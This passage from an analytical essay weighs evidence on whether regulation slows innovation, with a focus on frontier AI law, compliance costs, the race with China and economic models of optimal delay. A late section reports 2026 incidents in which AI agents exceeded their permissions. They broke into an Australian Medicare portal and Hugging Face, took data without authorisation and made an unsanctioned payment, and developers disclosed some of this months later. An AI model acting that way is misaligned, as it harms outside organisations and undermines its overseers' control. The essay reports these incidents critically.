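The first conclusion is correct but sets a low bar, because patenting in these fields was growing all over the world, and a rule could have slowed Europe's growth a good deal without causing a fall. Filings also rose faster in the rest of the world than in Europe in all four cases, but Tomić and Dragičević write that the EU did not lag the United States "or other comparators".

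Their second conclusion depends on the Green Deal and the AI Act, which both came with public money. The EU attached a €1 trillion investment plan to the Green Deal, and it passed a €43 billion programme for computer chips in the same years as the AI Act. Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they could not separate spending from regulation because the two were so closely correlated (above 0.95). It is also unclear whether the combination is what matters. Coria and Jaraitė (2026), in *Innovation under dual policies*, studied green patenting by Swedish firms and found no sign that emissions trading and research subsidies strengthened each other.

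The GDPR came without a matching subsidy, so it is the cleanest test of regulation alone, and European patent filings grew about 25 percentage points less than American ones. Tomić and Dragičević reply that the gap reverses among high-quality patents, which grew by 70.9% in Europe and 44.2% in America. They count a patent as high quality if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors from at least three. This is closer to a measure of international teamwork than of quality, since it includes a team spread across Munich, Paris and Brussels but not one spread across California, Texas and New York. The growth rates are still comparable if cross-border teams stayed about as common as before, but any rise in European collaboration would look like a rise in quality.

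They also compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries that had matched its earlier record on privacy patents. After the GDPR, the EU's figure was 4.6 percentage points below that of the mix. The difference was not statistically significant, but it could not have been at the usual 0.05 cutoff. The test ranks the EU against 11 other countries, so even the most extreme result would have a p-value of 1 in 12, or about 0.08.

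The result for AI is very weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act. The study dates the act's effect from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 and has only one year of data after it. The act did not become law until 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after its first filing, so inventions first filed under those duties will start to appear in early 2027. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, because companies can keep a training method secret or publish it instead.

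Tomić and Dragičević counted EU policy documents on AI since 2005 and found that AI patenting tracked the running total better than it tracked the date of the proposal. They interpret this as companies responding to Europe's growing commitment to govern AI. But patents and policy documents both increased during a worldwide AI boom, and officials had more reason to write about AI as more companies worked on it.

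The same paper also estimates how much of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States each of six factors could explain, using a different dataset that covers 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. The estimate for regulation is 1.7%, with a confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. The estimates are 51% for fragmented capital markets, 48% for the mix of industries and 34% for public research spending.

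The researchers measured regulation with an index of product market rules from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The index covers how far government rules restrict competition in general and does not single out data protection, climate or AI, so the 2% is not an estimate of the effect of the GDPR or the AI Act. The six shares also add up to more than 150%, which makes any one of them hard to interpret. Europe spends less on research because it has fewer high-tech companies, but that mix of industries is itself part of what needs explaining. The detailed checks on the results are in appendices that the published paper does not include.

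The study helps rebut the claim that European innovation collapsed under regulation, but it provides little evidence that regulation sped innovation up.

### Other explanations for Europe's lag

European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73%. Bradford (2024) cites these figures in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* and argues that digital regulation does not explain the gap. Bradford points instead to differences between Europe and the United States that would remain if the EU repealed its technology laws.

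American start-ups can reach a larger market from home than European ones. Amazon began by selling English-language books to the whole United States, while a European bookseller would have needed a different stock for each language and had to deal with different national laws. European start-ups can find their first investors but struggle to raise later rounds, and American pension funds and universities have been freer to back risky companies. European bankruptcy laws punish failure more severely, so founders take fewer risks. The United States also attracts more talent from abroad. Bradford, in her summary for the website ProMarket, cites a finding that 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups have an immigrant founder. She adds that rigid labour rules make it harder for European companies to hire and for workers to move.

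The timing supports her. Amazon, Google and Facebook were giants before the GDPR took effect, and it also binds them when they serve Europeans, so it cannot easily explain why they beat European rivals in Europe. But her critics can point to earlier laws. The legal scholar Anupam Chander has argued that permissive American law in the internet's early years, including rules that protected websites from liability for what their users posted, helped to make Silicon Valley. Those rules would have helped companies grow before they had to meet European ones.

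Several of Bradford's alternative explanations are also regulation, namely bankruptcy law, restrictions on dismissing staff and 27 sets of national rules. She argues that digital regulation specifically is not to blame, so someone who blames European law in general could agree with most of her argument.

Tomić and Dragičević disagree with Bradford about talent. They find that each year from 2018 to 2022, European organisations applied for 22 to 47 more AI patents with inventors based in America than American organisations did with inventors based in Europe, and they conclude that there was no brain drain. But patent records give an inventor's address, so a French engineer who moved to San Francisco, the kind of migrant Bradford has in mind, counts as American.

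A more serious difficulty is that explaining the gap doesn't measure the effect of a law. Europe might trail the United States mainly because of its capital markets and still have fewer start-ups because of the GDPR. Jin and colleagues' study of venture capital rules out lasting differences in capital markets or bankruptcy law as the cause of the fall in American investment, because it uses a triple-difference design. If the GDPR caused even part of that fall, regulation contributed to the shortage of capital that Bradford offers as an alternative explanation for the gap.

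## Does the evidence from other industries apply to frontier AI companies?

Regulation has measurably slowed firms such as app developers, young German companies and French firms with 49 employees. Frontier developers are a handful of companies, most of them very rich, that sell the same few models worldwide. Some of the ways regulation slows innovation apply only to small firms, and others depend on a type of rule that frontier developers do not yet face.

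### The compliance bill

Fortune reported in November 2026, from a securities filing, that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. If frontier AI law cost a developer $1 million a year, whatever its size, Anthropic would spend $250,000 a quarter on compliance, about 0.0015% of that revenue. The same $1 million would be 20% of the annual budget of a start-up that had raised $10 million to last two years.

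Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, so its revenue is not money it is free to spend. But even if the $1 million figure is a hundred times too low, the cost would be only about 0.15% of the company's revenue.

Nobody seems to have measured what California's SB 53 has cost developers in its first year, so the available figures are forecasts. AEI's *Why New York’s new AI legislation is problematic* estimates that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. At $100.61 an hour, the rate that economists working for California have used for lawyers, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000.

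The hours come from an unusual method: asking leading language models to read the act and guess. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, had tried the same method on a rule proposed by the Biden administration, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. They had expected it to take each company 333 hours, while Claude estimated 1,140, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. Rinehart concluded that official projections may be too optimistic, but two of the three models came close to the official figure. Trade groups also called the official figure too low, and the head of a crypto payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

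Official estimates do have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's audit office, which found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Such errors could be decisive for a start-up, but the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to matter for Anthropic.

Complying with the state laws mostly involves writing and reporting. According to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, review it every year, and publish a report with each new model. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Neither act requires specific tests, and developers can put the disclosures into the documents they already publish with their models. Winter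 and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, note that the state laws mostly require what the companies were already producing voluntarily.

These estimates leave out indirect costs. Senior researchers may lose time to legal review, and a company may delay a release until its lawyers are comfortable with the published report. A delay of a few weeks could cost a frontier developer far more than the paperwork does.

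Estimates for the EU's AI Act are higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% figure to a 2021 paper, so it is based on the draft that the European Commission proposed that year. An extra €400,000 would be a large expense for a small company that spends €1 million on a system, but a negligible one for a frontier developer.

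### Who the rules cover

Legislators can use thresholds to spare small firms. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) notes that California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is ten times the EU's 10²⁵. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier draft of the bill, estimates that a training run at California's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, which few young start-ups could afford. A company above the threshold with revenue below $500 million must still report safety incidents and publish a report with each new model, but it is exempt from the heavier duties.

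French firms slowed down just below 50 employees, so a $500 million revenue threshold could in principle have the same effect. A developer with that revenue and a 10% profit margin earns $50 million. A new cost of $1 million a year would take 2% of its profit, close to the 2.6% that Aghion and colleagues estimated for France. But the French cost grows with the firm, while California's mostly does not. At $5 billion in revenue and the same margin, the cost would be 0.2% of profit. The threshold might therefore deter a firm that expects to stay near $500 million, but would hardly deter one that expects to grow tenfold.

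The computation threshold has more serious problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Models of its kind do better with more time to work on an answer, and a count of training operations does not capture that improvement.

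The count is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include computation used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and had to restart. Regulators could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also start to cover companies that are far from the frontier.

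A threshold based on cost can become outdated just as quickly. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. Winter and Bullock note that the final training run for its base model apparently cost under $6 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They expect the list of companies at the frontier to change much more slowly than the models, and legislators without technical training can follow it more easily. A high enough spending threshold also exempts start-ups.

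A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does later, so officials can review it once. A bank can quickly make a safe product risky through bad management, so officials supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because many of the dangers lie outside any single model. For example, a spy could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety tests.

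A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that this would be obvious in an industry of five to ten firms. They concede that regulating the largest companies would not be enough if companies far behind the frontier could one day build models that help people make biological weapons, and they have no very good answer for those companies.

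California's act identifies frontier developers by their models, but it uses company revenue, including that of affiliates, to decide which of them have the heaviest duties. Revenue is a weaker test than research spending, because a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money and sells nothing would escape those duties.

### Approval and early choices

Rogers's evidence from medical devices concerns products that need clearance before sale, but none of the three American state laws requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model. If Congress created a licensing system, the evidence would become only partly relevant, because it concerns long-established devices.

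Nuclear power is a better guide to how early rules can affect a technology that is still poorly understood. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, report that engineers in the 1950s studied dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to favour those designs. Light water reactors then dominated the industry worldwide, although many experts at the time did not consider them the safest or most efficient type.

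A rich company is no better protected from this sort of mistake than a poor one. For instance, Bryan and Teodoridis fear that limiting the size of models could block progress on safety, because growing evidence suggests that more complex models may be easier to align with what their users want. Regulators are also bad at predicting which dangers will matter. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was more than 100 pages long but didn't mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which was released the following year.

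The three state laws mostly avoid the mistake made in nuclear regulation because they let each developer write its own safety framework. A law that required particular tests or training methods would be more likely to repeat it.

The evidence that rules can speed up innovation does not easily apply to frontier AI companies either. Carbon prices steered research towards cleaner technology because officials could count tonnes of carbon dioxide. The risk that a model will help someone start an epidemic has no comparable unit, so a regulator cannot reward a company for each reduction. A duty to publish test results might increase demand for better tests, but that is a guess.

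### The AI Act so far

The AI Act's duties for frontier developers are too recent to have produced much evidence, so researchers have looked for effects of its announcement.

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, used six years of data to compare the periods before and after the Act's announcement. The data covered approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings for AI health products and venture funding for European AI health companies. Nearly all of it showed no lasting, statistically significant change. The exception was an OECD dataset in which the EU's average differed from that of other countries.

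That is mildly reassuring, but six years of data may be too little to detect anything but a large effect. The rules for high-risk uses, which matter most for medical devices, do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. Device makers are also used to regulation, so a new law may worry them less than it would worry a software company.

Start-ups may have reacted more strongly. After the Commission proposed the act in April 2021, the number of new AI companies in the EU fell relative to the United States. The proposal could have deterred founders even though the law was still three years from passing, especially as they could not yet tell what it would require. But the United States was having an AI boom, which would have widened the gap even if European founders had ignored the proposal. Tomić and Dragičević's single year of patent data is not enough to show whether the proposal deterred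 founders.

Some AI products have reached Europeans late. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Apple said in June 2024 that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from EU users because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and they did not reach European iPhones until spring 2025. Neither delay came from the AI Act. The delays slowed adoption in Europe, but they do not show that Google or Apple built its next model any later.

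### Fifty rulebooks

The two most influential arguments against American AI rules are that states will write conflicting ones and that China will overtake the United States. Trump combined them in a November 2025 post quoted by CFO Dive, warning that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

CCIA, a trade group that lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, quantifies the first argument in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). It calculates its total in two steps.

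The smaller step concerns government contracts. CCIA expects the federal government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. It says AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and it assumes uniform rules would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a productivity gain of 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

The other $561 billion is tax revenue. CCIA starts with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. CCIA assumes that the government collects 17.3% of the extra income and adds up the revenue from 2026 to 2035. But it credits the whole gain from AI to preemption, which makes sense only if state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to the economy for a decade.

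If state laws would instead prevent a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. CCIA has no evidence for that share or any other, and the total depends almost entirely on which share is assumed. In another version of the calculation, Wagener, the group's chief economist, put the total at up to $269 billion.

CCIA also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025 through July. None of the 131 is one of the three frontier laws, because the count ends before California passed SB 53. The most pressing subjects of state AI law that year were deepfakes and chatbot safety, according to a review cited by CFO Dive.

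The argument is more convincing for businesses that use AI. Rinehart reports that economists working for California estimated the state's new rules on automated decisions would cost the businesses they cover about $835 million in the first year. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a failed Texas bill that would have required companies to assess the impact of any AI system that affected who got a job. Read literally, the bill could have applied to a company that advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. If fifty states passed different versions of that bill, many companies might well give up on AI.

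For frontier developers, the patchwork consists of three similar laws. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the strictest state in effect binds national businesses. That is a fair complaint from anyone who thinks the strictest state has gone too far, but a developer can often follow that state's rule everywhere. If it reports every incident within New York's 72-hour limit, it also meets California's 15-day limit.

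A company seems able to obey all three laws at once, so they do not yet conflict, but their requirements could still diverge. New York's regulators can write further rules, and if states count training computation differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

A single federal law would remove that risk, but Congress has not passed one. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues that the choice between a coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws is false, because the alternative to state laws is almost no lasting federal law. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic took a similar view when it backed SB 53, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that AI development would continue before Washington agreed on them. Its support suggests that it did not expect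 the act to cost it much. A company might also support a rule that burdens its rivals more, but SB 53 exempts most small rivals.

### The race with China

The second argument is that any rule that slows American developers helps China catch up. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that this argument assumes that a head start in AI lasts, that rules cause enough delay to matter, and that being first without safeguards makes a country safer.

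Abiri uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, to examine whether a head start lasts. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change employers and countries.

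This shows that American developers could lose most of a lead without strict regulation, but not that regulation would be harmless. If the lead is only a few months, as it still seems to be in late 2026, a rule that delays developers by a few months could erase it. Someone who thinks even a brief lead matters could accept all of Abiri's figures and become more worried about delay.

So the length of the delay is crucial. Abiri notes that China has its own rules, which since 2023 have required security assessments and content controls for AI services offered to the public. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. Most later models cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew what to submit, and by March 2025 China had registered 346 services.

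China has caught up with the United States while regulating AI more, at least at the national level. But Abiri reports that Beijing removed a general licensing requirement from its draft rules before they took effect. Chinese officials evidently thought the requirement would hold their companies back.

Some of Abiri's other evidence on delay is weak. Abiri cites Cohen and Tubb's review as showing that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, but the review's most likely result was no significant effect. A survey in which investors asked for clear regulation was about digital assets, not AI. Britain's financial regulator let selected firms test products under its supervision, and they got to market 40% faster than usual. But the scheme was a faster route through existing rules, so its success is little evidence of what adding new rules would do.

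Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. This is again the problem of fixed costs, which a size threshold can reduce.

American state laws add paperwork but no waiting period, so the China argument is weak against them. It is much stronger against a system in which officials must approve each model. A six-month wait like Baidu's could use up most of the American lead in released products, although a company could keep training its next model while it waited. Anthropic chose in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, so its managers presumably think the company can tolerate some delay.

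Abiri's third assumption is about whether speed is valuable. If a rival can copy a dangerous capability within months, developing it sooner may add little security and expose everyone to the danger earlier. People who believe a short lead could decide a war, or give one country lasting control of the technology, will disagree, and evidence about compliance costs cannot settle that disagreement.

### Rules that gather information

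Winter and Bullock start from the same uncertainty about what AI will be able to do and reach a position between the two camps. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, but spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate well later. They think governments have usually been terrible at predicting technology, but that hiring experts and setting up secure ways of handling information takes years. A government that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late, and may regulate clumsily in a panic.

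They therefore want rules that keep officials informed but let companies decide what to build. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information privately to a federal agency. Employees who warned the government about serious dangers would have legal protection from dismissal, even if their employer had broken no law. An agency, rather than the legislature, would define frontier models so that it could update the definition quickly.

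Winter and Bullock say that these measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. They describe the Biden administration's reporting rule as about five companies each sending one email every few months. This understates the work, since someone has to gather the information, and the official estimate was 333 hours a year. But even the crypto executive's figure of $815,500 would be trivial for companies of this size. The main danger is probably leaks, because a report detailed enough to help officials would also interest competitors and foreign spies.

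The benefit is harder to establish because information reduces risk only if someone acts on it, and a government that responded by blocking a release would impose the kind of delay that the China argument is about. Winter and Bullock reply that well-informed officials could respond less drastically in an emergency. They also argue against detailed rules now because regulation is hard to change once it exists. A critic could make the same objection to their own proposals, since a reporting rule that costs very little today could become the basis for a much more expensive one.

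## When does faster innovation do more harm than good?

Delaying a technology harms people only if they would be better off getting it sooner. Economists usually assume that they would, because inventors keep only part of the value of what they invent and so invest too little. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, notes that people who call for a pause in AI training assume instead that companies are moving too fast. Either could be true of frontier AI, because the companies that build it have reason to ignore some of its benefits and some of its harms.

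### The benefits and harms a developer ignores

Suppose a company could release a model six months early and earn an extra €1 billion. Its customers, and rivals that learn from its ideas, would gain another €4 billion that the company cannot charge for. The early release would also cause €2 billion of expected harm to outsiders, and the company would bear a tenth of that through lost business and damages. The company would make a net gain of €0.8 billion, so it would release the model, and society as a whole would gain €3 billion.

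If the expected harm is €8 billion, the company still gains €0.2 billion and releases the model, but society loses €3 billion. A company may also hold back a model that would benefit society. If the expected harm is €2 billion again and a release would lose the company €0.5 billion, the company would not release the model, even though doing so would leave society €1.5 billion better off.

A developer has too much incentive to hurry when its haste harms others more than it benefits them, and too little when the benefits are larger. Competition strengthens the incentive, because some of the profit from being first would otherwise have gone to a rival. A rule that delayed every release by six months would prevent losses where haste does net harm, but it would also destroy gains where haste does net good. Policymakers rarely have figures for these harms and benefits, so economists have built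 models to find out what determines which is larger.

### Why waiting can pay

The best-known model comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They imagine an economy of many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and nobody knows at the start whether it will.

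If the disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

People learn about the risk by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it has some chance of arriving each year, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming at all. In the economists' numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and such a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%.

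Before any disaster, a sector should switch to the new technology once

yearly gain from switching > (chance of disaster this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (present value of the loss if stuck)

In the example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, people discount the future at 4%, and a disaster would leave half of the sectors using the new technology stuck with it. Suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and would suffer damage worth three times its output. After 20 years, switching would add about 13 a year. The chance that a disaster hits that year and leaves the sector stuck is about 0.2%, but the loss would be about 21,100. The expected loss of about 44 exceeds the gain, so the sector should wait. By year 35, the gain has risen to about 23 and the expected loss has fallen to about the same amount, so the sector should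 switch.

The best path is gradual because less dangerous sectors should switch earlier than more dangerous ones. It starts slowly, speeds up as people become confident that no disaster is coming, and takes about 40 years to cover the whole economy.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years, and the sector in the example should wait until about year 48. This is partly because a more capable technology does more damage. At this growth rate, most of the technology's value also lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it, while permanent damage would continue through all those years.

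This result depends heavily on the values assumed. With 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate, people barely discount future damage, and it weighs seven times as much as it does with 2.6% growth. Faster growth can also bring adoption forward in the early years, or in sectors where the technology would still be worth using after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that economists know very little about the true values.

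Firms left to themselves would switch sooner, because they bear only part of the damage. If the firm in the example bore damage of about 1.7 times its output instead of three times, it would switch around year 27, eight years too early.

A tax on using the technology would slow firms down, but a uniform rate would not correct the order in which they adopt it. The firms that expect to bear the least damage would still go first, and they may do the most damage to everyone else. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. Taxing each sector for the expected harm its firms ignore would solve the problem, but officials would need very detailed information to set the rates. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler policy, which is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let other sectors choose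 whether to adopt it. They prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation, and find that combining one with a uniform tax is generally better than either alone.

The model describes how fast businesses adopt a technology, not how fast laboratories improve it, so it supports temporarily restricting dangerous uses more than slowing research. It also fits some dangers badly. A terrorist who wants help making a pathogen needs access to only one AI model, and keeping AI out of banks and schools would not prevent that.

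### Harms that only appear in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time alone reveals a technology's dangers, as if researchers could study them in a laboratory. Gans replies that some harms appear only when people use the technology, so waiting would teach regulators nothing about them. For example, a new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone has it.

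Suppose that, in Gans's two-period model, a technology brings €1 billion of benefits a year and has a 35% chance of also doing €3 billion of damage a year. The expected damage exceeds the benefits by €50 million a year, so a government that could learn nothing more would reject the technology.

If the government can withdraw the technology later, letting everyone use it for a year has an expected gain of €535 million, counting the second year's results at 90% of their value. The first year loses €50 million on average, but it shows whether the technology is harmful, and the government allows its use to continue only if it is safe. A year of laboratory testing that never missed a harm would be worth slightly more, €585 million, because it avoids the first-year loss. Testing that caught only half of all harms would be worth €270 million.

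If nobody can withdraw the technology, releasing it to everyone loses €95 million on average. Releasing it first to a little under half of users, and to the rest only if no harm appears, gains about €90 million. The partial release provides information while limiting the permanent damage. Gans argues that when adoption is permanent, the chance to learn should make an optimistic government more cautious and can make a pessimistic one bolder.

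A second paper, Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), compares two competing lines of research, either of which might prove harmful. Banning one in advance can mean losing a valuable technology, because more research might make it useful enough to outweigh its harms. Gans concludes that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand.

The first paper's examples are mostly job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. A society can survive these harms, notice them and respond, but learning by using the technology doesn't help with a harm that nobody survives.

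### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, took on that extreme case. In the simplest version, advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works. Society should keep using AI as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

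A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10, so society should use AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and society should stop using AI once the left side reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, so society should never start.

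How soon the left side reaches 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, while at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
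|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones finds it unappealing that people with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would accept almost any risk for unlimited wealth, and much of the economic literature uses higher values.

Longer lives would justify accepting far more risk than greater wealth would. In a second version, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. With a coefficient of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable risk at 10% growth would rise to 29%. This is because extra goods soon add little benefit, while extra years of life directly offset the risk of death.

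Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also ends humanity's future, should accept less risk. But in the model, giving more weight to the future does not always reduce the acceptable risk. If consumption becomes infinite, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% when AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% when it does, because many later generations would live longer too.

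In the model, the choice is between using AI and stopping, but regulators more often choose between using it now and using it slightly later. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build the technology and asks how much safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the average yearly income of about $85,000. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, it is justified to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

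By the same arithmetic, a delay that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 a person, so it would be justified if it cost less than about 12% of a year's income. The weak point is the assumed cut in risk, since a delay that nobody uses to make the technology safer costs money without reducing the risk.

### Which assumptions matter for frontier AI

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting depends on harms that are hard to undo and that people can discover without using the technology. Gans's case for moving sooner depends on harms that appear only in use and on being able to withdraw the technology. Each argument applies to some frontier AI. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once its files are on thousands of computers. Testers can check before release whether a model gives help with weapons, but they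 cannot predict how a chatbot will affect a generation of students.

Jones's answer depends more on what faster progress brings than on how people learn. If it mostly makes rich countries richer, even a small risk of extinction is too high. If it cures diseases, someone using the same method can accept considerably more risk.

### Harm to outsiders in 2026

This year's incidents were all far smaller than the disasters in these models, but they show how slowly developers can learn about harm. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases of misbehaving models that OpenAI had published by 16 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In a case that the company rated critical, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model being tested made a payment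 with cryptocurrency that the testers had not given it.

An Australian case had larger consequences. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicines for an internal test broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed unpublished statistics and file names. The portal held no individual medical or financial records. According to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox. The government set up a taskforce to investigate, and Australian taxpayers will presumably pay for it.

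In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns* reports that an independent researcher later found signs that the agents had been probing the site since May, and told Reuters that catching this at the time could have prevented the breach. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that the company's agents left on a disused German wiki.

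Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July and September in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In its September report, Anthropic judged that the models had given too little weight to evidence that the systems were real.

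These cases undermine the assumption that a lack of reported incidents means none have happened. Australian officials heard nothing about the Medicare breach in July and August, although it had already happened and OpenAI had either not yet found it or was still investigating. The cases also make it harder to separate learning in the laboratory from learning through use, because the Medicare breach and Anthropic's incidents came out of tests meant to be internal. Even a company that holds back a release can harm outsiders while it tests the model.

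The published cases cannot show how common such behaviour is, and OpenAI has warned against using them that way, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. But in a statement quoted by IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the company said that the industry had not solved alignment (making models do what their developers intend) or monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." OpenAI has a commercial reason to play down such problems, so the admission carries some weight.

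People also cause harm with AI deliberately. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Many attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This is closer to Gans's kind of harm, which people can notice and defend against. But nobody can reverse the adoption of open models, and delaying the next frontier model would not take them away from attackers.

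### What delay would have cost

People harmed by a technology's late arrival are harder to identify than people whose systems an AI agent breaks into. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, gives a rare measurement of what such people miss. Among about 106,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and did so without more false alarms.

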